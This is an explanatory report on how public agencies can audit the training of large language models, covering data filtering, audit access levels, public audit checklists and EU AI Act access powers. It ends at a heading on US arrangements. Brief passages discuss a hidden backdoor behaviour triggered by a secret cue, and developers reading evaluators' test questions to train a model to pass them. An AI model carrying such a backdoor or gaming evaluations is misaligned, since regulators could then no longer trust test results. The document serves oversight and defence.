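# How governments can audit the training of AI models: the tools that exist and the capacity that is missing

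## What there is to audit in a trained model, and which public bodies might do it

A training-level audit of an AI model examines how a developer made the model, including the data, the code, the training run and the file of numbers that training produced. It goes beyond the more familiar method of questioning a finished chatbot and marking its answers. Public agencies are gaining legal powers over large AI models, and some of what they want to know cannot be learned by talking to the product, such as whether a company trained on hospital records or whether somebody planted a behaviour that appears only on a secret cue.

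Most of the models at issue are large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this loop to produce essays, answers and computer code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into six stages: gathering and cleaning data, pretraining, post-training, building the model into a product, releasing it, and monitoring and updating it afterwards. Nearly everything a training-level audit examines comes from the first three stages.

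### From raw web pages to a released model

Outsiders can rarely follow those stages. Companies offer the most capable models only through their own interfaces, and *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) notes that even the strongest downloadable models typically come without the data, code and recipes behind them. One well-documented exception is Olmo 3, a family of language models released in late 2025 by the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. Its larger version has 32 billion weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine how a model behaves. That is small by commercial standards, but developers of bigger models follow the same kinds of steps.

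In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They used a blocklist to remove spam and adult sites, and dropped pages that were too short, too long, too repetitive, too full of symbols or not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies, near copies and repeated boilerplate left 9.7 billion. They then sorted the pages into 480 bins, by 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, and trained many tiny models on different blends to predict which blend would give the best test results. The final training corpus contained 5.93 trillion tokens: 76% web pages, 14% academic PDFs, 7% code, and most of the rest mathematics.

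Besides the corpus, this stage leaves behind the raw pool, the filtering code, the classifiers that graded the pages and a count of what each filter removed. The discarded material can matter as much as what was kept. To filter out academic PDFs with personal information, the Olmo team used one language model to assess from the first page whether a document held sensitive details about a person, and a smaller one to classify the type of document from its first 5,000 characters. The team then applied its own rules about which types to remove, which excluded 4.9% of the pool. An auditor checking how well the developer protected personal data would want those rules, which the finished model does not contain, and a sample of the documents they missed.

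Pretraining begins with random weights. The training program feeds in a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicted it and adjusts the weights slightly. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo, each batch held about 8 million tokens and the run covered 5.5 trillion, so the program adjusted the weights more than 600,000 times. The run took about six weeks on up to 1,024 chips. A common rule of thumb counts six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per weight per token, which puts the run at about 10^24 FLOP.

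The training code, settings, logs and checkpoints remain after training. The settings include the batch size, the order of the data and the learning rate, which controls how far each step shifts the weights. The logs record the prediction error throughout the run, along with crashes and restarts. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during the run. At two bytes per weight, one checkpoint of the larger Olmo takes 64 gigabytes, and a full training state, from which the run could resume, takes several times that, so developers have a reason to delete some. A developer who wants to keep a very good record can do so. *SwaFlow* (2026) trained a suite of experimental language models on Olmo's corpus, saved a state every 20 billion tokens and published 386 of these states together with the order of the data. Anyone can restart training from one of them or regenerate the text used in any step.

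The Olmo team then trained the model on 100 billion tokens of higher-quality text and worked problems. They did this in two parallel runs, merged the resulting weights, and trained on another 100 billion tokens with many long documents. Because the weights at this point don't come from one continuous run, the training is harder to retrace from start to finish.

In post-training, the next stage, the team trained the model first to imitate sample answers (supervised fine-tuning), then to favour the better of two answers (preference tuning), and then to earn rewards on problems, many of which had answers that a program could check (reinforcement learning). For supervised fine-tuning alone, the team trained four versions with different learning rates and used test results to decide what to carry forward. Post-training therefore leaves behind sample answers, preference pairs, reward programs,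 rejected versions and many internal test results.

Ettinger and colleagues published the data, code, logs and checkpoints for each stage, though they warn in a footnote that the released training mixes are reconstructions of what the runs sampled. Xu and colleagues did much the same for Apertus, a model family led by two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre. They released its weights, code, datasets and separate checkpoints for the stages of post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build and test most advanced commercial models, though it accepts that trade secrets sometimes justify withholding this information.

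### Why the behaviour sits in the weights

In ordinary software a programmer writes the rule and an inspector can find the line. A benefits program that turns away applicants under 18 contains, somewhere, a comparison with the number 18. Nobody writes such lines for a language model. Programmers write code that passes the input through layers of multiplications by the weights, and more code that adjusts the weights during training. In its simplest form the adjustment is

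$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L(w_{\text{old}})$$

*w* stands for all the weights together and *η* for the learning rate. The loss, *L*, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the batch. The gradient, ∇*L*, gives the direction to change each weight to raise the loss, and how fast the loss would rise. Suppose the corpus contains "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.2. The loss on that token is 1.61, compared with 0.11 if the probability had been 0.9. The update adjusts billions of weights to make "Paris" slightly more likely, and the next batch adjusts the same weights to fit different text. After 600,000 updates, the fact about Paris usually depends on many weights that are also used for grammar, arithmetic and other material in the corpus.

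Two of the Olmo models, Think and Instruct, share an architecture and a base model but behave differently. Think writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, while Instruct answers directly. An inspector who compared the code that runs them would find almost nothing to explain the difference, because it comes from further training that changed the weights. Printing out the 32 billion weights would not explain it either, though researchers have tools that recover some structure from them.

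### Audits and capability tests

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. A capability test only measures what a model can do, such as the share of a set of mathematics problems it solves, and needs no claim or standard to check against.

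Olmo 3 provides an example of each. Its strongest version scored 96.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and anyone with a few chips can repeat that test. Ettinger and colleagues also state that they did not try Olmo 3 on four held-out benchmarks before release, a precaution against tuning the model to the tests. An auditor could not confirm this by questioning the model, and would need job records and logs, and perhaps interviews. The two activities overlap, because if the MATH problems had leaked into the training corpus, the 96.2% would partly measure memorization, and an auditor would have to search the corpus to find out.

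Some writers call any structured evaluation an audit. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes internal audits, which a company's own staff carry out and whose results are seldom shared outside the company, from external audits by independent parties. An audit by a public agency is external, and its main difficulty is getting the evidence.

### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts audits by what the auditor is allowed to see and do. The table uses the paper's definitions and adds questions to illustrate them.

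| Access | What the auditor has | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Does the model give bomb-making instructions in reply to any of these 500 prompts? | Is there no prompt at all that would draw them out? |
| Grey-box | Some internal values as well, such as the probabilities of words | How likely does the model find the next sentence of this newspaper article? | Would an ability that the developer trained away return after a little more training? |
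| White-box | Weights, internal activity, and the means to train the model further | Does that ability in fact return? | Which documents did the developer filter out of the corpus, and why? |
| Outside-the-box | Data, code, documents, internal test results | Did the corpus contain known images of child abuse? | How does the finished model respond to a prompt that nobody has tried? |

Black-box auditing is limited in principle as well as in practice, because a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but cannot, without further assumptions, rule out failures. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user's opinions. A black-box auditor can pose as a conservative and as a liberal and compare the replies. A white-box auditor can train a small classifier, or probe, to predict the user's politics from the model's internal activity.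 If the probe fails, that is stronger evidence that the model does not tailor its replies to politics, though not proof, since the probe may have been too weak. If it succeeds, it shows that information about the user's politics is present in the model, but not that this information affects the replies.

Grey-box access varies in degree. The form closest to white-box access is what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, in which auditors may run any process they like on the weights but cannot copy them. Outside-the-box access concerns how the model was made, and someone with full access to the weights may have none of it. Writers use these terms differently. Brundage and colleagues count training data as part of white-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues put it outside the box. An agency that negotiates only for "white-box access" could therefore end up with the weights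 but not the training data.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) treats access as one of three resources an auditor needs, along with the number of queries the auditor can make and the size of the probe the auditor can train.

### The public bodies and their questions

No single kind of agency covers every part of auditing a trained model, and the agencies that might take on parts of it want different things. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reviewed EU, US and Chinese policy documents and grouped their technical demands into data, computing power, models and outputs. In every group, they found rules that depended on tools that were immature or did not exist.

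Among public bodies, AI testing institutes work most closely with the models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart in the Commerce Department (CAISSI, known as CAISI until autumn 2026) test whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and whether its safeguards hold. Brundage and colleagues report that the two institutes' pre-release tests found safety problems that developers then fixed. Most of this work is capability testing. The training record becomes relevant when an institute has reason to doubt a score, for instance because the developer may have trained the model on similar questions.

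The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, has to know which models fall under the stricter rules and whether their developers have assessed and reduced the risks. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. By the rule of thumb above, Olmo 3 used about a tenth of that. A developer's compute figure is the kind of claim an audit can check, but in 2024 Reuel and colleagues could not point to any method for verifying even that a large training run was taking place.

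Market surveillance authorities, the national agencies that police products on sale, check whether products that contain AI, such as hiring tools or medical devices, comply with the rules for their class. For high-risk systems, this check can extend to the data, since the Act expects data sets to have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. In certain cases a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state designates, examines the technical documentation and development procedures before the product reaches the market, as Verma and colleagues describe.

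A data protection authority is mainly concerned with the training corpus. It would ask whether the developer collected personal data and on what legal ground, whether a user can get the model to reveal that data, and what the developer can remove if a person objects. Filter rules like those for the Olmo PDFs are directly relevant to the first question, and tests of the finished model to the second.

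Consumer protection agencies check whether companies do what they promise. A promise such as "we do not train on your conversations" is one of the clearest claims a training-level audit could test, because the conversations are either in the training corpus or not. It is harder to be sure that the company has handed over the whole corpus.

National audit offices examine the government itself. They check whether a ministry that bought or built an AI system knew what it was getting, followed the rules and spent the money sensibly. Their access to the system is often no better than the ministry's own. An audit office could retrace the training of Apertus from published files, but if the ministry rents a closed commercial model, the office may find only a contract, some documentation and a login.

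It is debatable whether agencies should do this work themselves. Brundage and colleagues observe that governments typically do not conduct audits directly, and they would prefer that private auditors do most of the work while the state sets standards and punishes violations. They argue that private firms can pay more and grow faster, and that distributing the authority makes politically motivated investigations less likely. They also discuss at length the known problem that an auditor paid by the company it audits has an incentive to be lenient. A regulator that cannot examine a corpus or a set of weights itself has little means of telling a careful private audit from a lenient one.

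## Audit checklists written for readable software, and where they fail on trained models

Most of the checklists that public auditors use for AI come from the auditing of ordinary software, which depends on reading the program. That method suits systems like the one the Netherlands uses to pay housing benefit and three other allowances, in which programmers have turned the legislation into automated rules. According to a 2022–2023 paper of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, these rules calculate 15.8 billion euros a year in allowances for 5.7 million households.

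### How an auditor checks a benefits program

The auditor starts from the requirements, a written statement of what the program must do. For housing benefit, one requirement is that the applicant lives in the Netherlands and has either Dutch nationality or a residence permit. The source code, the text that programmers write and the computer carries out, should contain a line that checks this, something like `if lives_in_nl and (is_dutch or has_permit)`. The auditor traces each rule in the law to its line, and each line back to a rule. This reveals any part of the law that the program ignores and any condition that somebody added without parliament's approval.

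The auditor then runs test cases. Three yes-or-no conditions give eight possible kinds of applicant, three of which should pass, and the auditor can try all eight. For amounts, such as an income limit, auditors usually test one euro below the limit, the limit itself and one euro above, because programmers often confuse "less than" with "at most".

Code can be changed after an auditor reads it, so the auditor also checks the change log and the access rights. The log should give a date, an author and a reason for each change. The auditor picks some changes and asks for the approval and the test results. Only current staff whose jobs require it should be able to alter the program, and none of them should be able to approve their own changes. The auditor also confirms that the version under review is the one in use, for instance by comparing hashes. A hash is a short number computed from a file,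 and changing a single character of the file almost certainly changes the hash.

### What public auditors took over

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, carried much of this method into its AI framework. *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists 31 practices under governance, data, performance and monitoring, each with questions to ask and evidence to collect. GAO wants requirements traced from an agency's mission down to the component that meets them, a practice it took from its software development guide. It asks auditors to collect specifications, code and operating parameters, and to run test cases through the models to check whether the results are reproducible. Where an agency buys its system, GAO wants the contract to provide access to data, models and parameters.

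GAO also added items for machine learning, in which a program derives its rule from examples. It tells auditors to examine samples of the training data, check how the developers separated training data from test data, and compare accuracy across demographic groups. After launch, auditors should look for drift, which occurs when real-world conditions change from those in the training data. One participant in a GAO forum gave the example of a system trained on 2019 traffic, which might have been of little use in 2020, during the pandemic.

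The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom had published a joint white paper with a catalogue of audit questions the year before. Bundesrechnungshof's *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* draws on the five offices' experience with traditional software projects and IT procedures, on pilot audits of machine learning and on research. The offices had few live cases to learn from. Britain's National Audit Office remarked in *How to audit artificial intelligence models* that it was not coming across many examples of machine learning in public decisions.

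The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published *Checklist for AI Auditing* by an outside expert (Galdon Clavell, 2024), though the checklist does not necessarily reflect the Board's position. Galdon Clavell asks for readable code, a version history, a digital signature over the whole package, a data dictionary defining each field in a database, and white-box tests of the design and code. She submitted the text in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. Its scope includes natural language processing, but she describes the method as working for systems that make decisions about people "based on known data sources".

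That phrase fits the machine learning that public bodies mostly had at the time. A typical model took a table with columns such as income, rent and household size, and predicted one thing, such as the risk that a claim was wrong. An auditor could list its inputs and compare its predictions with what investigators later found. A large language model has no input columns and no single task, and much of what it writes has no agreed right answer to compare it with.

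Revisions to the checklists are slowly catching up. The five audit offices updated their white paper in 2023, according to *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI* from Riksrevisjonen, the Norwegian audit office. In June 2025 the European Data Protection Board published a training guide by Enrico Glerean. Its chapter *Auditing AI systems in practice* collects checklists from standards and research, but leaves legal compliance to other experts. In *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms*, Brand and Hoffmann (2025) include generative AI and large language models in a framework for national audit offices, and still find a gap in the existing audit processes.

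### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

The best evidence of what such a checklist finds in practice comes from the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer). It developed an assessment framework in 2021, partly because the government had no set of basic requirements for algorithms, and applied it the following year to nine algorithms in nine public organisations. The full report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), groups the questions under governance, model and data, privacy, and IT controls, with ethics questions under all four. The 24 questions on model and data include whether the organisation justified its choice of training settings and whether it kept training and test data apart.

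The auditors chose algorithms that affected many people and that they thought likely to have problems, so the results can't be generalised to government algorithms as a whole. They asked each organisation to explain, with documents, how it had limited each risk in the framework. They also held interviews and saw the models. At least two auditors rated every control as effective, partly effective or not effective, then judged the remaining risk as low, medium or high. The organisations could respond before the ratings became final. An algorithm failed if the remaining risk was high on even one important element.

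The three algorithms that passed are all technically simple. One helps decide whether a person is medically fit to drive, one matches traffic fines to the addresses of vehicle owners, and one sends municipalities signals for checking welfare payments. The traffic-fine algorithm did well largely because of the arrangements around it. The collection agency had a written agreement with the vehicle registry on service quality, and regularly monitored availability, performance and disruptions.

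Of the six that failed, the algorithms for housing benefit, state pensions and pandemic support for businesses failed mainly on IT controls. The organisations could not adequately show that only the right staff could access the data or change the algorithm. The other three, which belonged to the police, the migration directorate and the agency for identity data, had several kinds of problems. The police had made no privacy impact assessment and had collected data on nationality that their calculations did not use. The identity agency had outsourced an image-recognition system that assesses passport photographs. Its contract contained no clear agreements about the algorithm, so the agency did not know which features the system used and could not check whether it still worked properly.

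Only two of the nine were technically complex: the photograph system and a police system that learns from past data to forecast where crime will occur. Both failed, but two cases are too few to show that complex algorithms tend to fail checklists, and the recorded reasons (a poor contract, a missing privacy assessment, no check for bias) could have applied to software as simple as a spreadsheet.

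The auditors also noticed that organisations processing many cases often took a lack of error messages as a sign that everything worked. This is risky with a rule-based program, which may drop a record without reporting it. It is riskier with a language model, which usually raises no error when it misreads an application and produces a fluent, wrong answer.

### The same items applied to two systems

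Suppose the Dutch benefits department used a large language model to read each application for housing benefit and either approve it or refer it to an official. The table applies eight items from the checklists to the existing kind of rule-based program and to the language model.

| Checklist item | Taken from | Rule-based benefits program | Large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace each requirement to the component that carries it out | GAO | A list matching each rule in the law to a line of code. Exists, or the auditor can draw it up. | A map from each rule to the weights that apply it. Does not exist. The auditor can read the written instructions given to the model, but they do not guarantee its behaviour. |
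| Code that a reader can follow | Galdon Clavell | Commented source code. Exists, and contains the rules. | Code for training and running the model. Exists, but contains no rule about housing benefit. |
| A version history | Galdon Clavell | A log of changed lines, with reasons. Exists in a well-run department. | Dated and signed weight files, with the settings of each run. A developer can keep these, but two versions may differ in billions of numbers, none with its own reason. |
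| Access rights that match people's jobs | Algemene Rekenkamer | A user list to compare with the staff list. Should exist; the department could not adequately show this in 2022. | The same lists for the weights, data and training machines. Can exist in full, though at the developer and not the department. |
| A data dictionary | Galdon Clavell | Definitions of "income", "rent" and "household". Exists. | Definitions of fields. Do not exist, because the corpus is mostly running text. A list of sources and filters is the nearest substitute; the Olmo 3 team published one, but few commercial developers do. |
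| No variables that encourage discrimination | Algemene Rekenkamer | A list of variables, with the legal reason for using nationality. Exists. | A list of variables. Does not exist. The model may infer nationality from a name or a turn of phrase. Comparing its answers to matched applications gives partial evidence. |
| Tests of boundary values and extreme cases | Galdon Clavell | A test for every condition and limit. Exists, or the auditor can run it. | Tests on a sample of applications. Can exist, but cannot cover every case. |
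| Reasons for the training settings | Algemene Rekenkamer | Not applicable, since nobody trained anything. | Records of trial runs and of the choice between them. Exist at careful developers; the Olmo 3 team, for example, compared four learning rates. |

A language model's developer could fully satisfy the checklist items on access rights and training settings, and most of the item on versions. A ministry can also ask for the documents for these items in a contract, and the EU AI Act now requires developers to keep some of them.

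The checklist item on readable code can mislead auditors. The core code that runs a language model can be as short as a few hundred lines, so an auditor could honestly mark it as readable and still know nothing about who will get housing benefit.

The item on tests fails because a language model has too many possible inputs to test. The residence rule had eight, but a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10^500 different texts of 100 tokens, and an application letter is usually longer. The auditor also cannot test one case per condition, as with ordinary code, because the model has no written conditions.

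Sampling the training data, as GAO recommends, has a similar problem because a sample can miss rare documents. A random sample of 10,000 rows will represent a table of benefit claims well. But if one in a million of Olmo 3's 9.7 billion deduplicated web documents held a medical record, there would be 9,700 such documents, and a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of including any of them.

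The checklists would work much better if the language model only copied the income and the rent from a letter into a form, and the old program then applied the law. The decision would stay in readable code instead of being made by the model. Copying also has right answers, so an auditor could take 500 letters and count the model's mistakes.

### Whether source code is the right thing to ask for

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that auditors put too much weight on source code even for ordinary software, because disclosing the code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to show that an automated process is fair.

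They give several reasons why disclosing code is not enough. Code is hard to read, and even experts can miss what a program will do in unusual circumstances. No general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given kind of behaviour. An agency could also disclose one program and run another. The outcome may depend on things outside the code, such as the input data or a random draw. With machine learning, the rule itself comes from the data.

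The argument that agencies need not disclose their programs relies on cryptography. Before deciding any cases, an agency publishes a commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, which fixes the program without revealing it. With each decision, it then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which is mathematical evidence that the committed program, applied to this person's data, gives the announced result. The proof reveals neither the program nor the data. A tax authority could use this method to show that it selects returns for inspection by one fixed rule, without telling tax evaders what the rule is. Kroll and colleagues call this consistent use of a fixed rule procedural regularity. An agency can still apply a discriminatory rule consistently, and they treat fairness as something designers must plan for separately.

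The idea has reached at least one regulator through Galdon Clavell, who lists zero-knowledge proofs and reverse engineering as alternatives when an auditor cannot get the code. For a large language model, the commitment is easy because a hash of the weight file is enough. But proving each answer takes far more computation than producing it, and the proof would show only that a particular set of weights gave the answer, not why.

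Defenders of checklists can accept nearly all of this, because many failures in public software have little to do with the code. They arise because nobody knows who can change the software, who is responsible for it, or what the supplier promised. A checklist finds such failures cheaply, and just as easily when the software is a language model as when it is a decision tree.

The Dutch results partly support both sides. The Algemene Rekenkamer reports that its auditors could often see the models and explain in outline how they worked. Six of the nine algorithms failed anyway, which fits the claim that access to the code is not sufficient. The auditors also found most of the failures through documents and interviews, without needing the code. But inspecting the models did help them establish that the algorithms at six organisations used no variables such as nationality. They could not establish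 this for the passport photographs, because the agency itself did not know the variables. Even there, someone could have tested the system without the code by feeding it a varied set of photographs and comparing the rejection rates.

The audit supports the defence of checklists. All six failures involved weak IT controls, which an organisation can fix without understanding anything new about its algorithm. Such faults persist. DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that a later survey by the same audit office counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested. The government had not properly assessed the risks of around half of them, and only 5% appeared in the official register. DutchNews' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reports that in February 2026 justice ministry inspectors criticised the probation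 service for using faulty algorithms to estimate whether offenders would commit new crimes.

The checklist was weaker on bias, because the auditors mostly asked whether an organisation had checked for it. Usually the organisation had not, and some lacked the expertise to do so. The police forecasting system learned from historical records, which will be skewed if officers used to patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others. The Algemene Rekenkamer could report that the police had never checked for this, but it could not tell from paperwork whether the forecasts were skewed. That required running the system and comparing the results.

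## What agencies can demand by law, and what they have received

The Dutch auditors could inspect most of the nine algorithms because public bodies ran them. A company that trains a language model has no general duty to open it to an agency. An auditor's access therefore depends on a statute that compels the company or an agreement the company was willing to sign. The European Union has chosen statutes, which since August 2026 have allowed access even to a model's weights. The United States and the United Kingdom rely mainly on agreements.

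### Information requests under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act distinguishes general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, from AI systems, the products people build with them. The AI Office supervises the models, while national authorities supervise most of the systems under different rules. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Office's escalating powers over models. The Office can ask for information, then evaluate the model, and finally order the developer to change it or take it off the market. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, though developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the underlying rules.

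Article 91 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a developer for the documentation that the Act requires developers to keep, and for "any additional information that is necessary" to judge whether the developer complies. The request must include its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before sending the request.

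Prighter's *Annex XI* reproduces the list of what the documentation must contain, including the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and information about the training data, such as its type, origin and curation. The makers of Olmo 3 could have met the data requirement with a few pages about their sources and filters. The AI Office would then have their description of the corpus but none of the documents in it. The annex also requires the amount of computation used in training, but a developer can supply that number without handing over the logs that support it.

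Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than 9 billion euros. Article 101 of the Act applies the same 3% cap to refusing information or access, although Christoph gives a lower cap of 1% for those refusals. The threat of a fine deters false answers only if the developer thinks somebody could detect them, so the AI Office needs to be able to inspect the model directly.

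### Evaluations, and access to the weights

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The office may do so to check compliance if the answers to its information requests were insufficient. It may also evaluate a model, without first requesting information, to investigate systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that the Act associates with the most capable models. Such an investigation typically follows a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

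For either purpose the Commission may request access to the model through programming interfaces (APIs) "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Article 92 does not mention the model's weights, although a language model's behaviour comes from its weights.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) filled that gap. It has been in force since 10 August 2026, and its second article lists what an access request may cover:

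- access through APIs, and internal access;
- the source code;
- the weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the means to inspect and change the system's state while somebody is interacting with it;
- every level of access that the developer gives its own employees.

In Casper and colleagues' terms, this is white-box access plus the code portion of outside-the-box access. Suppose the AI Office suspects that somebody has planted a behaviour in a model that appears only in response to a secret cue. Through an API, its experts could only guess at cues. With the rest of the list, they could search the weights and internal activity for traces of the cue, then alter that activity mid-answer to see whether the behaviour changes. Employee-level access matters because staff can often use versions of a model that customers never see, including versions without the usual refusals.

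A developer could formally comply and still make an evaluation impossible, for instance by offering a very slow connection. Half a million test questions take about six days at one query a second, but most of a year at one a minute. The Commission can therefore set minimum speeds in its decision, and the developer must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

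The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. Otherwise, the developer could read the test questions, learn what the Commission suspects, and train the model to pass those questions. But without logs, the developer will have no record of its own to check against the Commission's if the two sides later disagree about what the evaluators did, or if something leaks.

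The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. Before appointing one, it has to consider whether the expert shares ownership, staff or funding with any AI developer, and any contracts between them going back at least 12 months. The developer can object that an expert is not independent or not qualified. Christoph warns that few people outside the companies are qualified to evaluate the most advanced models, and a strict reading of the independence rule would leave even fewer to choose from.

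The regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market in urgent cases before opening formal proceedings, if it has preliminary evidence of an infringement. The Commission has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. A request for information or access restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time the case is in court.

### Whether the AI Office can obtain the training data

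The list of what an access request may cover omits the training corpus, checkpoints and the logs of the training run. An agency might be unable to answer some questions from the weights alone, such as whether a company trained on hospital records.

The omission arguably makes no difference, because the regulation introduces the list with "may include", which leaves it open. The Commission can request whatever access a developer's employees have, and some employees can read the corpus. The developer must also provide access to every element of the model needed for the evaluation.

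The argument that Article 92 does not cover training data seems stronger. The article gives access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and a training corpus is material used to make the model, not part of it. An implementing regulation cannot widen the Act it implements. Where legislators wanted an authority to see training data, as with high-risk systems, they wrote "training, validation and testing data sets".

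The AI Office may do better to request "additional information" under Article 91. The Act obliges developers to publish a summary of their training content. If the AI Office suspected that a summary left out a large collection of pirated books, it could argue that some access to the corpus was necessary, since it could hardly check the summary otherwise. The developer would probably offer less than the full corpus, perhaps a list of sources or the results of searches run by its own staff. The Court of Justice has not settled what "additional information" covers. The AI Office could more easily defend a demand for specified extracts, or for a search under its supervision, than a demand for a full copy of several trillion tokens.

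### The rules for high-risk systems

The Act gives authorities much clearer access to data when they examine a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 74 gives a market surveillance authority full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data sets, as far as its tasks require. The authority can get the source code only on a reasoned request, and only if it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have exhausted tests and checks based on the data and documents, or found them insufficient.

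Under the EU AI Act, regulators can demand the data for a high-risk system, but the code only as a last resort. For a general-purpose model, the Act lists the code and weights among the things they can demand, but not the data. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, when a typical high-risk system was a predictor trained on a table of past cases. The data are the obvious place to look for bias in such a system.

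Notified bodies, which examine some high-risk systems before sale, get the same access to data under point 4.3 of the European Commission's *Annex 7*. Under point 4.5, they can also get access to the trained model and its relevant parameters, again as a last resort.

Authorities can make little use of these powers yet. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* lists the dates, which legislators amended in July 2026. Article 74 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the definition of a high-risk system and the requirements for such systems will apply only from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, authorities have no high-risk requirements to enforce, so they don't need the data.

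Even after 2027, an authority may not receive the data sets it most wants. For example, a small company that builds a hiring tool on another firm's language model can hand over the few thousand examples it used for fine-tuning, but it has never seen the model's training corpus. The amended Act requires the model's supplier to agree in writing to give the toolmaker the information and technical access it needs to comply, but this helps the toolmaker more than the authority. If an authority cannot finish its investigation without information about the model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information under Article 75(3). The AI Office then decides which information is relevant.

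### When one company makes both the model and the product

The July 2026 amendments also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems whose maker developed the underlying model, which would include ChatGPT and Google's Gemini app. The office also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some categories, including critical infrastructure, regulated products and systems for the courts.

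For the systems it supervises, the AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority, including access to data sets and source code under Article 74. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office* sets out how it may use them. A company may decline to answer a simple request, but any answer it gives must be accurate. If the Office issues a formal decision, the company must answer, and it can face a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover if it does not.

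Officials can also inspect a company's premises in the EU. They may examine and copy "books, data and other material" relevant to their task, question staff and seal rooms. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. The AI Office can also order a company to keep all the data and documents needed to assess compliance. Articles 91 and 92 don't provide for such an order, which is a weakness because developers have good commercial reasons to delete old checkpoints.

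Access to data sets still depends on the product being high-risk, which a general chatbot usually is not. The inspection power has no such limit, so it could reach raw training data if the data bear on a rule that already applies to the product. One such rule in the Act, in effect since 2 December 2026, bans systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers a system not intended to produce such material if its "design, training, architecture, capabilities" or user features make that output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, and if it lacks adequate safeguards. An official investigating an image generator under this ban would therefore have a good reason to ask what pictures it was trained on.

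This is probably the AI Act's strongest legal basis today for obtaining a raw training corpus, but it is narrow. It covers only companies that make both the model and the product, or that run the largest platforms. The right to enter applies only to premises in the EU, but many developers keep their data in American data centres. Remote inspection may help, but it needs more cooperation from the company than a visit does. The AI Office may use what it collects only for the Act's purposes, so it could not simply pass a suspicious data set to a privacy regulator.

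Under Article 58 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a data protection authority can obtain access to a company's premises and equipment, and to all the personal data it needs for its tasks. These powers are relevant to AI training because a corpus drawn from the web is full of personal data. In April 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into the use of Europeans' public posts on X to train Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Because the law is limited to personal data, it would not help an official find out whether the answers to a safety test had leaked into the corpus.

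As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of the Commission using Article 91 or Article 92 against a model developer. It may still have sent requests, since neither article requires it to announce them, and a structured dialogue can take place in private. The Commission has also had these powers for only four months. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, it opened its first case against X within months of the rules taking effect, but Christoph notes that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. He expects the AI Office to ask more of companies that have not signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for models, of which Meta is the most prominent.

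### The United States: agreements, an unpublished framework and subpoenas

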